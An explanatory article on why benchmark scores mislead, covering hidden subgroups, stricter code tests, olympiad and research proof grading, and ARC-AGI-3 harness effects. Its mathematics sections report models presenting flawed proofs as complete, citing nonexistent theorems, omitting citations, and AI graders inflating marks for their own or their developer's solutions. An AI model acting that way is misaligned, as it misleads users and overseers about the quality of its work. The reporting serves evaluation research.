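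Sometimes a model can't be right every time because the prompt leaves the right output uncertain. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that each task has a reliability ceiling that no model can exceed. This ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. Arithmetic and fully specified programming tasks have a ceiling of 100%, so the task itself doesn't prevent a model from being right every time.

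Suppose a customer asks for a flight "next Friday", and half of the people who write this mean the Friday of this week. A model that always books the later date is consistent but right for only half of the customers. If those two dates are the only possible answers, Majumdar's ceiling is zero, because the prompt does nothing to narrow them down. The model is still right half the time, so the ceiling isn't a maximum percentage of right answers. The model can remove this limit by asking which Friday the customer means. A request for a moving poem is different, because readers disagree about what is moving, and no extra detail in the prompt would settle it for all of them.

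## How does an average score hide a specific kind of error?

A model that fails the same few items every time may do so because they belong to a subgroup, a set of items that share a feature such as a topic, a format or a required skill. The average score is the same whether a model's errors are scattered across the benchmark or all in one subgroup.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model answers 990 correctly, so it scores 99%. All ten errors are among the 20 items that involve time zones. The model's accuracy is 50% on those 20 items and 100% on the other 980.

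We can estimate the error rate in real use by reweighting, which means multiplying each subgroup's error rate by its share of the work and adding up the results. If a fifth of a travel company's requests involve time zones, and the error rate is 50% on those and 0% on the rest, the error rate in use is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0%, or 10%.

| Share of items involving time zones | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
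| None | 0% |
| 2%, as in the benchmark | 1% |
| 20%, as at the travel company | 10% |
| 50% | 25% |

The first row shows how a perfect score can hide a kind of error. If the designers had left out the 20 time zone items, the model would have scored 100%. The usual bound on its error rate, about 0.3% for 980 items, wouldn't apply to time zone questions. Similarly, a text-only version of Humanity's First Exam would have hidden most of the models' errors, which came from misreading images.

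Designers can also miss a subgroup by accident. If 2% of tasks involve time zones, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of including none.

Reweighting can change which model looks better. Suppose a second model scores 98% on the benchmark, with errors spread evenly across all kinds of items. At the travel company it would still be right 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the first model. The 90% is a rough estimate because it depends on only 20 items. The Wilson interval for 10 errors in 20 items is 30% to 70%, so the first model's error rate in use could be from 6% to 14%.

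Two models with the same average can also make different errors. *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures of ChatGPT* (Kirchberger, 2026) tested GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 316 questions of a German medical licensing exam. Each answered 289 correctly, or 91.5%. They missed 16 of the same questions, and each missed 11 that the other got right. On the questions that medical students find easiest, both models scored 98.9%. On the hardest, GPT-5 Instant scored 78.1% and Gemini 81.3%, so someone who asked mainly hard questions would get a wrong answer about a fifth of the time.

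### Collapsed lungs and hip fractures

A label such as "lung cancer" covers several conditions that look different on X-rays and other scans. If nobody has labeled these conditions separately, a good average score for a program that reads the scans can hide poor results on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

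The most worrying example was a model that looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.87 overall. But a radiologist who reviewed its errors found that many of the cases it had missed were patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and only 0.77 on those without.

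In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, so the average mostly reflected patients doctors were already treating. Untreated cases can be fatal, and they are the ones a hospital would most want the model to find.

A second model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those across the neck of the thigh bone. By these figures, neck fractures were 13% of the total but about 7 of the 12 that the model missed.

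Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but they may leave out an important one. Experts can also look for patterns in the model's errors, but they may miss a rare one. A program can also sort the cases into clusters and compare their error rates. On the pneumothorax cases, clustering produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of patients had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On another set of X-rays, clustering didn't separate the known subgroups well. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes missing labels as a continuing problem in this field and proposes a way to find subgroups without them.

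### Testing one skill at a time

Software engineers often test a program's functions separately. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this idea to language models in a method called CheckList. Testers list the skills a task requires, such as understanding negation, and use templates to generate many simple sentences for each skill. Some tests have an obvious right answer. Others make a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as swapping one place name for another. A third kind makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding an insult, which shouldn't make the model rate a message as more positive.

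In November 2019, the researchers tested commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. These were some of the failure rates:

| Example of the test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
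| Swapping one place name for another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |

Even a score for each subgroup can hide a narrower weakness. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a benchmark of movie reviews. They scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the 18% of reviews that contained a negation, so a breakdown by negation would not have revealed a problem. But BERT failed 84.8% of the CheckList test sentences in which the negation came at the end. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of those, but it failed 30.2% of the sentences in which a neutral phrase separated the negation from a compliment.

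The team behind Microsoft's system already had its own negation tests and years of customer feedback, but it still found many bugs it hadn't known about in a five-hour session with CheckList.

These systems are long out of date, and the failure rates come from sentences that researchers wrote to test one skill. To estimate errors in real use, we also need to know how often customers write such sentences. If 1% of comments end with a negation like the one about the plane, getting them all wrong adds about one percentage point to a system's error rate.

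### Finding weak subgroups automatically

Benchmarks are now often too large for people to sort by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe the skill each item requires. A program then grouped similar skills and kept dividing the groups until it had a tree that ran from broad skills down to single items. At each branch, a statistical test checked whether the tested model's accuracy was below a chosen threshold. The method reports a broad skill as weak only if the sizable groups within it are weak too. Otherwise, it looks further down the tree for narrower skills that are weak.

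On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyze shapes. To check whether such weaknesses were real, the researchers built trees from some of a benchmark's items, then sorted the remaining items into them. Models generally scored below the threshold on the remaining items in weak groups too.

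A low score in a subgroup can also come from how answers are scored. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a subgroup of requests about communication in sensitive contexts. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied with them.

EvalTree can't find weaknesses in a model with a perfect score, because that model scores 100% in every subgroup. But its tree still shows how many items each subgroup has. If a subgroup has only 20 items, a model could get them all right and still have an error rate of up to 14% on that kind of work.

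Testers then need new questions. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that starts from benchmark questions and has a language model write more. The program alternates between trying unfamiliar topics and varying earlier questions, and favors directions that have already led to failures. It uses web searches and code to help establish the right answers, then groups the failures by the kind of mistake. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it found 10 groups of failures, compared with 4 from existing benchmarks, although the total number of grouped failures was similar (about 110 and 120).

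DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36 to 46% of the generated questions, depending on which benchmark the search started from. These figures don't estimate its error rate in use, because the program searched for failures.

These methods describe errors in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) offers a shared list of error types, based on the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets.

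### Publishing the result on every item

Outsiders can look for weak subgroups only if they know which items a model got wrong. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, April 2023) proposed that researchers publish this information. One of its examples was a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised the score without improving the system.

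They made four recommendations:

1. Researchers should break results down by features that affect performance, or that might.
2. Benchmark designers should vary those features systematically and label each item with them.
3. Researchers should publish every system's result on every item.
4. They should also publish the items' labels and other details, so that others can do their own analysis.

Few researchers did this at the time. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. They blame tight page limits, a lack of reward for the extra work, and researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first.

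Three years later, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticized testers for still routinely discarding item-level results after calculating the average. The researchers behind it built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project that has gathered scores for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks in a common format. Contributors can include item-level results but don't have to, and the researchers say such data is still rare. Testers now have the tools to follow the *Science* proposal, but most haven't done so.

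One reason not to publish test items is that they can end up in training data. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing each item's labels and result without its text. Outsiders could then check the scores of the labeled subgroups, though they couldn't look for new subgroups.

### Weak subgroups that arise by chance

If testers check enough subgroups, some will look weak by chance. Suppose the ten errors on the 1,000-item benchmark are scattered at random, and a tester divides the items into 50 subgroups of 20. There is a 60% chance that at least one subgroup will contain two or more errors. That subgroup's error rate will be at least 10%, ten times the average, even though the model has no special weakness there. If the tester tries five unrelated ways of dividing the items, the chance of finding such a subgroup rises to 99%.

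The time zone example is different if the tester named the subgroup in advance, because the chance that ten random errors would all fall in those 20 items is less than one in a billion billion. That figure doesn't apply if the tester chose the subgroup after seeing the errors, since the tester can always pick 20 items that include all ten.

Burnell and colleagues advise researchers to name the important features in advance where they can, and to adjust for the number of comparisons they make. With 50 subgroups and ten errors, a tester could require three errors in a subgroup before calling it weak. Errors scattered at random would produce at least one such subgroup less than 4% of the time. EvalTree does not correct for the number of comparisons and suggests a stricter threshold instead.

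Testers can also check a suspected weakness on new items. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) did this in *Measurement Under Selection* with Claude Haiku 4.5, which correctly answered 56 of 115 questions about documents. In one analysis, they used part of the set to check whether error rates differed with any of 34 features of the questions and documents. For 20 features, the error rates with and without the feature differed by at least 10 percentage points. Only one difference, of 36 points, passed an ordinary significance test, and it failed after a correction for the number of features. On the held-back questions, that difference shrank to 5 points.

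A real weakness showed up much more consistently. In another test, the model had to find a code in a set of linked tables. It got 65% of the questions wrong when finding the code took a chain of three lookups, and 7.5% wrong when a single lookup replaced the chain. The gap between the two error rates was 67 percentage points on the first half of the questions and 48 on the second.

Strict checks miss real weaknesses when there are few items. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests of 115 to 160 questions in which one subgroup had a true error rate 15 points higher than the rest. Their method confirmed the difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points, depending on the test, for the method to confirm it in about 80% of simulations.

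Adding more questions of the suspected kind makes the check much more sensitive. If a model gets two out of 20 time zone questions wrong, the tester can write 200 more. A model with a 1% error rate on such questions would get about two of the 200 wrong, and one with a 10% error rate would get about 20 wrong.

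## What did harder mathematics exams find in models with perfect scores?

Each answer on the AIME, a US mathematics exam, is just a whole number. Students who do well on it can go on to the USAMO, which requires full proofs, and the best of them then compete at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AI models that answered nearly every AIME problem correctly have also been tested on these later exams.

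### Full marks for final answers

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and a version called Grok 4 Heavy, which considers several hypotheses in parallel. Grok 4 Heavy scored 100% on AIME 2025, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records*. The standard Grok 4 scored 90.8% when Balunovic and colleagues gave it each problem four times.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro both scored 100% without tools. GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 94%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% without tools, so the 100% that Kim and colleagues cite for it presumably came from runs in which it could execute code. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 99% when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own test of GPT-5.2,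 which is about one missed problem in every three sittings of the 30-problem exam.

The score was lower on harder problems, even though the grading was much the same. On FrontierMath, which also requires short answers, GPT-5.2 Thinking with Python solved 40.3% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 14.6% of those in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

### How a wrong argument gets the right number

Suppose the problem is to find the largest value of ab + bc + ca when a, b and c are non-negative and add up to 3. A model tries a = b = c = 1 and correctly answers 3, but it hasn't shown that other numbers can't do better. The same guess would fail if the problem were to find the largest value of a² + b² + c², because equal numbers again give 3, while 3, 0 and 0 give 9. An exam graded only on final answers can expose this method only if it includes a problem of the second kind.

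A faulty solution can also reach the correct final answer by coincidence. When the real answer to an AIME problem is a fraction m/n, the exam usually asks for m + n. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example in which the right and wrong pairs of values, 9 and 20 in one case and 7 and 22 in the other, both add up to 29, so the wrong pair also gets the mark. In another example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. The paper calls this a miracle step. The model may have remembered the answer or found it in a way it did not write down.

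*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) checked the steps of solutions as well as their answers. On average across models, 85.0% of solutions failed the check for logical gaps, and 59.7% failed the check for generalizing from a few small cases. Larger models gave more right answers, but the share of solutions with both a right answer and valid steps did not rise as steadily.

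### Grading the whole proof

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the six problems of USAMO 2025, starting within hours of the problems' release. They eventually tested eleven models, with four attempts per problem for each model. Each of the four graders had been on their country's IMO team or had reached the final stage of selection for it. The graders practiced grading on three problems from the previous year and wrote a marking scheme for each new problem, since the USAMO doesn't publish one. Two graders independently marked each solution out of 7 points.

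An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10.3, OpenAI's o3 had 9.1 and o4-mini had 8.0. These four models earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2.0 points, and only one of their 168 solutions, by Grok 3, got full marks.

Both the difficulty and the grading had changed since the AIME, and the total scores alone can't separate their effects. The solutions to Problem 5 help to do so. The problem asks for all positive integers k that make a certain expression always a whole number, and the answer is all even numbers. The model QwQ worked out that every even number qualifies but gave "2" as its final answer, apparently because it was trained to end with a single number in a box. On a final-answer exam, a model could get Problem 5 right by testing small values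 of k and guessing the pattern. Here the graders required a proof, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7.

The graders noted the first serious error in each failed solution, most often flawed logic. Models also relied on assumptions they had not proved, and o3-mini often called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it. Many models tried the same wrong approach on all four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find anywhere, and did so in all four of its attempts at Problem 6. The models' arithmetic and algebra were mostly correct.

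The models almost always presented their failed solutions as complete, whereas people who fail an olympiad problem usually know it. The notable exceptions were two attempts by o3 on Problem 2, in which it admitted that it had no rigorous proof. Ernest Davis, who tested o1-preview in 2024, and the AI critic Gary Marcus thought the most important finding was that the models so rarely admitted failure. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, they wrote that the real challenge was to get models to say "I give up".

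AI graders missed most of this. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking schemes and a correct solution to each problem, and asked them to mark the same work. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders had given them 0.9. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human graders', but it favored solutions by OpenAI's models.

Four months later, Balunovic and colleagues tested six models on the 2025 IMO. Each model wrote 32 proofs for every problem and picked the best in a knockout tournament, judging the matches itself, and human graders marked the winner. These are the results of the three models that also appear in their AIME table:

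| Model | AIME 2025, final answers | IMO 2025, proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 38% |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 32% |

GPT-5 scored 16 points on the IMO, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. Grok 4 did better than Gemini on the AIME but much worse on the IMO, where many of its first responses were little more than a final answer. The table probably understates the gap between the two kinds of exam, because each AIME answer was a single attempt, while a tournament selected the IMO proofs from several attempts. One grader who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that the IMO scores would have been below 10% without it.

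### From near zero to full marks

These results are now out of date. By July 2025, Grok 4 Heavy, which had scored 100% on AIME 2025, had scored 61.9% on USAMO 2025, according to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025). The USAMO problems had been public for months by then. At the IMO the same month, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that this was a smaller advance than it looked. Its writer had said in March that o3-mini already had much of the ability needed for the USAMO problems it was failing, and that small improvements would probably be enough. This fits Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 could solve nearly all the hard competition problems it tried, but not on every attempt. It also fits the tournament's effect, since a model that writes one good proof among many bad ones gains a lot when the good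 one is picked.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% (40 out of 42 points) on that year's USAMO, according to Enterprise DNA. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. A jury of three models marked the solutions first, and the research team then reviewed every solution by hand (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*). The manual review makes the scores easier to trust, because AI graders had done badly a year earlier.

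At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai in July, the model dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), solved all six problems for a perfect score of 42, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei announced that its Celia system also scored 100%. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that the IMO's organizers received the solutions for marking. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

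The problems were new, so the models could not have memorized the solutions, and the marking covered the whole argument. That rules out the two main doubts about a perfect AIME score. But with only six problems, a perfect score is still compatible with an error rate of up to 39% on similar problems, by the calculation we used for the AIME. Luck is a less likely explanation because other systems did equally well. The investor Deedy Das said that he gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. These were informal tests on the same six problems, so they are weak evidence of how the systems would do on different ones.

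High scores soon became cheap. The software company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, earned 30 points in a run that cost 12 cents, one point more than it needed for gold.

### Research problems

Unlike olympiad problems, research problems aren't guaranteed to have a solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, and there are no past exams to practise on. A team of mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI on research problems. After a pilot round in February 2026, the project ran a second batch of ten problems in June, which it had requested from mathematicians in many fields.

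The grading also changed from an exam's marking scheme to a standard closer to a journal's. Paid experts met at Harvard for two days and accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, which journals call "accept with minor revisions". Only publicly available models could enter. OpenAI was the only AI company to agree to the rules, and three academic groups also took part.

The best system solved six or seven of the ten problems, depending on how borderline proofs are judged, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The system came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University and used a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. OpenAI's own entry, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, solved four or five. With only ten problems, a difference of two could easily be chance, but the organizers say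 this kind of checking and feedback helps.

The models were good at finding obscure results in the literature and carrying out long calculations. In one case, a model completed an approach that the problem's authors had considered but found too tedious. Other failures were familiar from the USAMO. The systems produced a lot of worthless text, and some spent almost $1,000 on a single wrong answer. They also left out many citations to work they had used. Lauren Williams, a member of First Proof, said one might call this plagiarism if a person did it.

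*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), a paper from the same month, explains that such proofs are slow to mark because one false statement in the middle can ruin a proof even if every later step follows correctly from it, and there may be no obvious sign of the error.

Final answers are much quicker to mark, and Dekoninck and colleagues also use them to test research mathematics. Their benchmark, ArXivMath, takes questions from recent papers, and models must answer without internet access. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had resolved an open problem. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5% overall. Even if all its mistakes had been on those 25 questions, it would have got about 92% of them right.

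As on the AIME, a right answer doesn't show that the model could prove the answer is correct. But models have helped prove new results. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had proposed a proof for a narrow version of an open question in statistical learning theory. The researchers working on the question verified the proof and reviewed it with outside experts.

Across the three research benchmarks that Dekoninck and colleagues now run, the best model's score rose from a little under 20% to 80.6% in about a year. These figures are partly estimates, because not every model has taken every test.

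### Checking and repairing proofs

A model may write a good proof of one theorem and still be unable to tell whether another proof is valid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests both skills with ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks. In some tasks the model writes a proof, and in others it checks one, fills in missing steps or reconstructs parts that the testers have hidden. The proofs use a very simple logical language whose rules fit in a short prompt. A program marks them, so the scores don't depend on a human or AI grader.

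The problems are about abstract statements such as "if A then B", so mathematical knowledge helps little. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reportedly scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, scored 6% on one proof-writing task, and o3 scored 22%. On an easier proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. Those three models score within four points of one another on MATH-500.

The most revealing failure was inconsistency. For example, a model writing a long proof might conclude "A" from "if A then B" and "B", which is a mistake because B may be true for some other reason. When shown that step on its own, the same model may correctly say that it doesn't follow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found many cases of this general kind, even in the best of the 24 models they tested. They also found models that reversed their verdict halfway through an answer, and models that were much too confident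 about the steps they had filled in.

These models seem to have learned the rules but apply them unreliably over a long argument. That would explain why it helps to have a second model check the work, as the First Proof entrants did. Further evidence comes from Arkoudas and Batzoglou's marking program, which ignores small notation slips and reports the first real error. It showed that models often had a sound overall plan but made mistakes in carrying it out.

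ProofGrid is a narrow test. Mathematicians rarely write proofs in the small steps it requires, and a model that is clumsy at this can still do useful mathematics. ProofGrid covers models from late 2024 onward and reports strikingly fast progress over that period, although no model could solve the hardest tasks.

### Which failures lasted

Models became good at olympiad proofs in about a year. The best score on the USAMO rose from 30% on the 2025 exam to 95% on the 2026 exam, and full marks at the IMO followed four months later. Their odd habit of putting every answer in a box faded sooner, and Balunovic and colleagues already saw less of it at the 2025 IMO.

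False claims of success lasted longer. Dekoninck and colleagues measure them with BrokenArXiv, a benchmark that asks models to prove statements that recent research papers have shown to be false. A model gets 3 points for saying that the statement is false, 2 for admitting that it can't prove it, 1 for proving a different statement without saying so, and 0 for claiming to have proved it. A model that always admitted it couldn't prove the statement would score 66.7%.

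When the benchmark began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved the false statements. By August, GPT-6 Astra did so in none of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and said in the other 91 that it could not find a proof. It also labeled all 13 of its wrong answers on ArXivMath as guesses. This is the "I give up" that Davis and Marcus had asked for. GPT-6.1 Sol also claimed no false proofs in the August edition and labeled all its wrong answers as guesses. Some other models do much worse on false statements, as the latest scores show:

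| Model | ArXivMath, October | BrokenArXiv, October | ArXivLean, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon ranks second on final answers, but that score doesn't show that it still bluffs. On false statements, it scores well below a model that always gives up.

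ArXivLean requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. It is the hardest of the three, even though a reviewer first removes results that would be unreasonably hard to write in Lean. Claude solved 25 of the 53 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 19, a small enough gap that the order of the top models is uncertain. A model with a low score may still have good mathematical arguments that it failed to turn into code.

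AI graders of written proofs have improved more slowly than AI provers. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, found that AI graders often identify a fatal error but still give generous partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a proof that lacked a necessary assumption. Dekoninck and colleagues now use a model to decide whether two final answers are equivalent, a task on which it matched the correct label 99.65% of the time. They rely on Lean for full proofs in their current tests.

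An exam also supplies the questions, so it can't show whether a model would choose good ones. Dekoninck and colleagues gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to find a topic and write a post for the researchers' blog. The two posts by OpenAI's agents were technically strong, but each was a long account of a single problem that a general reader could not follow. Only Claude Opus's post was both relevant and new, and it still needed editing.

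## What have harder tests of code, knowledge and reasoning exposed?

The later mathematics exams required full proofs, which revealed faults that a final answer can hide. Designers of other tests have marked the same work more strictly, added answer options and harder questions, switched to a new kind of task, or judged models by the standards applied to professionals. Models scored lower at first after each change. Some of the low scores came from kinds of mistakes that the old test couldn't reveal, while others mainly reflected harder questions.

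### More tests for the same programs

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python exercises. A model reads a description of a function and writes the code, and automatic tests check whether it works. Half of the exercises had seven tests or fewer. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed that wrong programs often passed these tests.

One exercise is to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. The output happened to be in order for the lists in the original tests, but not for a list containing 6, 8 and 1.

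To write more tests, the researchers showed ChatGPT a correct solution to each exercise and asked for difficult inputs. A program then produced about 1,000 more by making small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. To pass, a model's code had to give the same output as the correct solution on every input. The new version, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per exercise, compared with 9.6 in the original.

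GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the harder tests. Both scores are for the same programs, so 20 of the 145 that passed the original tests were wrong. At that rate, a model with a perfect score on the original tests would have written about 23 wrong programs out of 164.

The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Adding only six or seven well-chosen tests per exercise to the originals lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, almost as far as the full set did. The most useful additions were tests that other models had failed, which suggests that different models tend to fail on the same inputs.

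Liu and colleagues also report that the stricter tests changed the ranking. Two open-weight models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but overtook it on HumanEval+. This evidence is weak, because their leads were only two and six exercises and each model wrote only one program per exercise. When the researchers had the models write 200 programs per exercise, with some randomness, WizardCoder was behind ChatGPT on both versions of the test and Phind was ahead on both, so the order didn't change.

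Eighteen of the original reference solutions, or 11%, were also defective. A function for checking dates, for example, rejected December 31, 1999, because its programmer had left out some brackets. Additional tests based on wrong solutions would have failed correct programs, so the researchers rewrote all the solutions. For 83 exercises, they also specified which inputs were valid, so that programs wouldn't fail for mishandling invalid ones.

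Researchers still use both versions in 2026. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a paper on pretraining (the first stage of a language model's training), includes them among its tests of code. But developers of the strongest models now compete mostly on longer programming tasks.

### Ten options instead of four

MMLU, the test of 57 academic subjects, gives four options per question. In 2024, Wang, Ma and colleagues released MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options and more questions that require reasoning. Models scored 16 to 33 percentage points lower on it than on MMLU.

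Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of that drop. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score will fall by 3 points, from 85% with four options to 82% with ten. Even a model that guessed on every question would lose only 15 points, from 25% to 10%.

Extra options can also expose partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the others will be right half the time. If six options are added and it can rule out only three of them, it has to guess among five and will be right only a fifth of the time. The lower score is a better measure of the model's knowledge, which was just as incomplete before the options were added.

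The rest of the drop must come largely from harder questions. The total scores can't show how much, because MMLU-Pro changed the questions and the answer options together. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact, misread the question or miscalculated. MMLU-Pro left more room for strong models' scores to differ, but those scores alone don't identify any new kind of error.

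Most of that room is gone. Tech Jacks Solutions' news brief *Epoch AI Updates Frontier Benchmarks After Latest Model Releases* reports that the best models now cluster above 89%. Artificial Analysis has moved MMLU-Pro to its list of legacy tests.

### From still puzzles to games without instructions

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few colored grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are harder. Models improved quickly on both versions between late 2024 and late 2025, as developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

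ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 game-like environments. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, then plan how to reach that goal. The test also counts the player's actions, so a model can't get full marks by trying everything.

Models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2, but they initially scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It presents these scores as evidence that models are far behind people at exploring and acting in unfamiliar settings.

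Later results made that interpretation less certain. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, gives one newer model's scores under two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the provider adapter, keeps the model's own reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

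| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter let the model keep its reasoning instead of relying on its notes, as it had to in the standard harness. With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score in the standard harness. So an inability to explore, infer goals or plan can't explain most of the 37 points it lost in the standard harness.

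ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same interface and all the information needed to solve each game. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that harness. The software company MindStudio argues that the adapter may be closer to real use if products such as ChatGPT normally preserve reasoning between steps. But MindStudio objects to OpenAI's launch chart, which compares Astra's 99.9% with the scores of older models tested under less favorable conditions.

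Both arguments have merit. Someone choosing a product should use the score obtained under the conditions in which the product runs. Measuring progress requires similar conditions for the old and new models, so 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with GPT-5.5's 0.43%. That is still a very large improvement, but GPT-5.5 may also have lost points by losing track of its reasoning, so its score probably understated how much it could understand.

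The software around a model can also make a large difference. In July 2026, a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho builds a working program of each game's rules, tests the program and uses it to plan. Its score isn't directly comparable with Astra's scores, which come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

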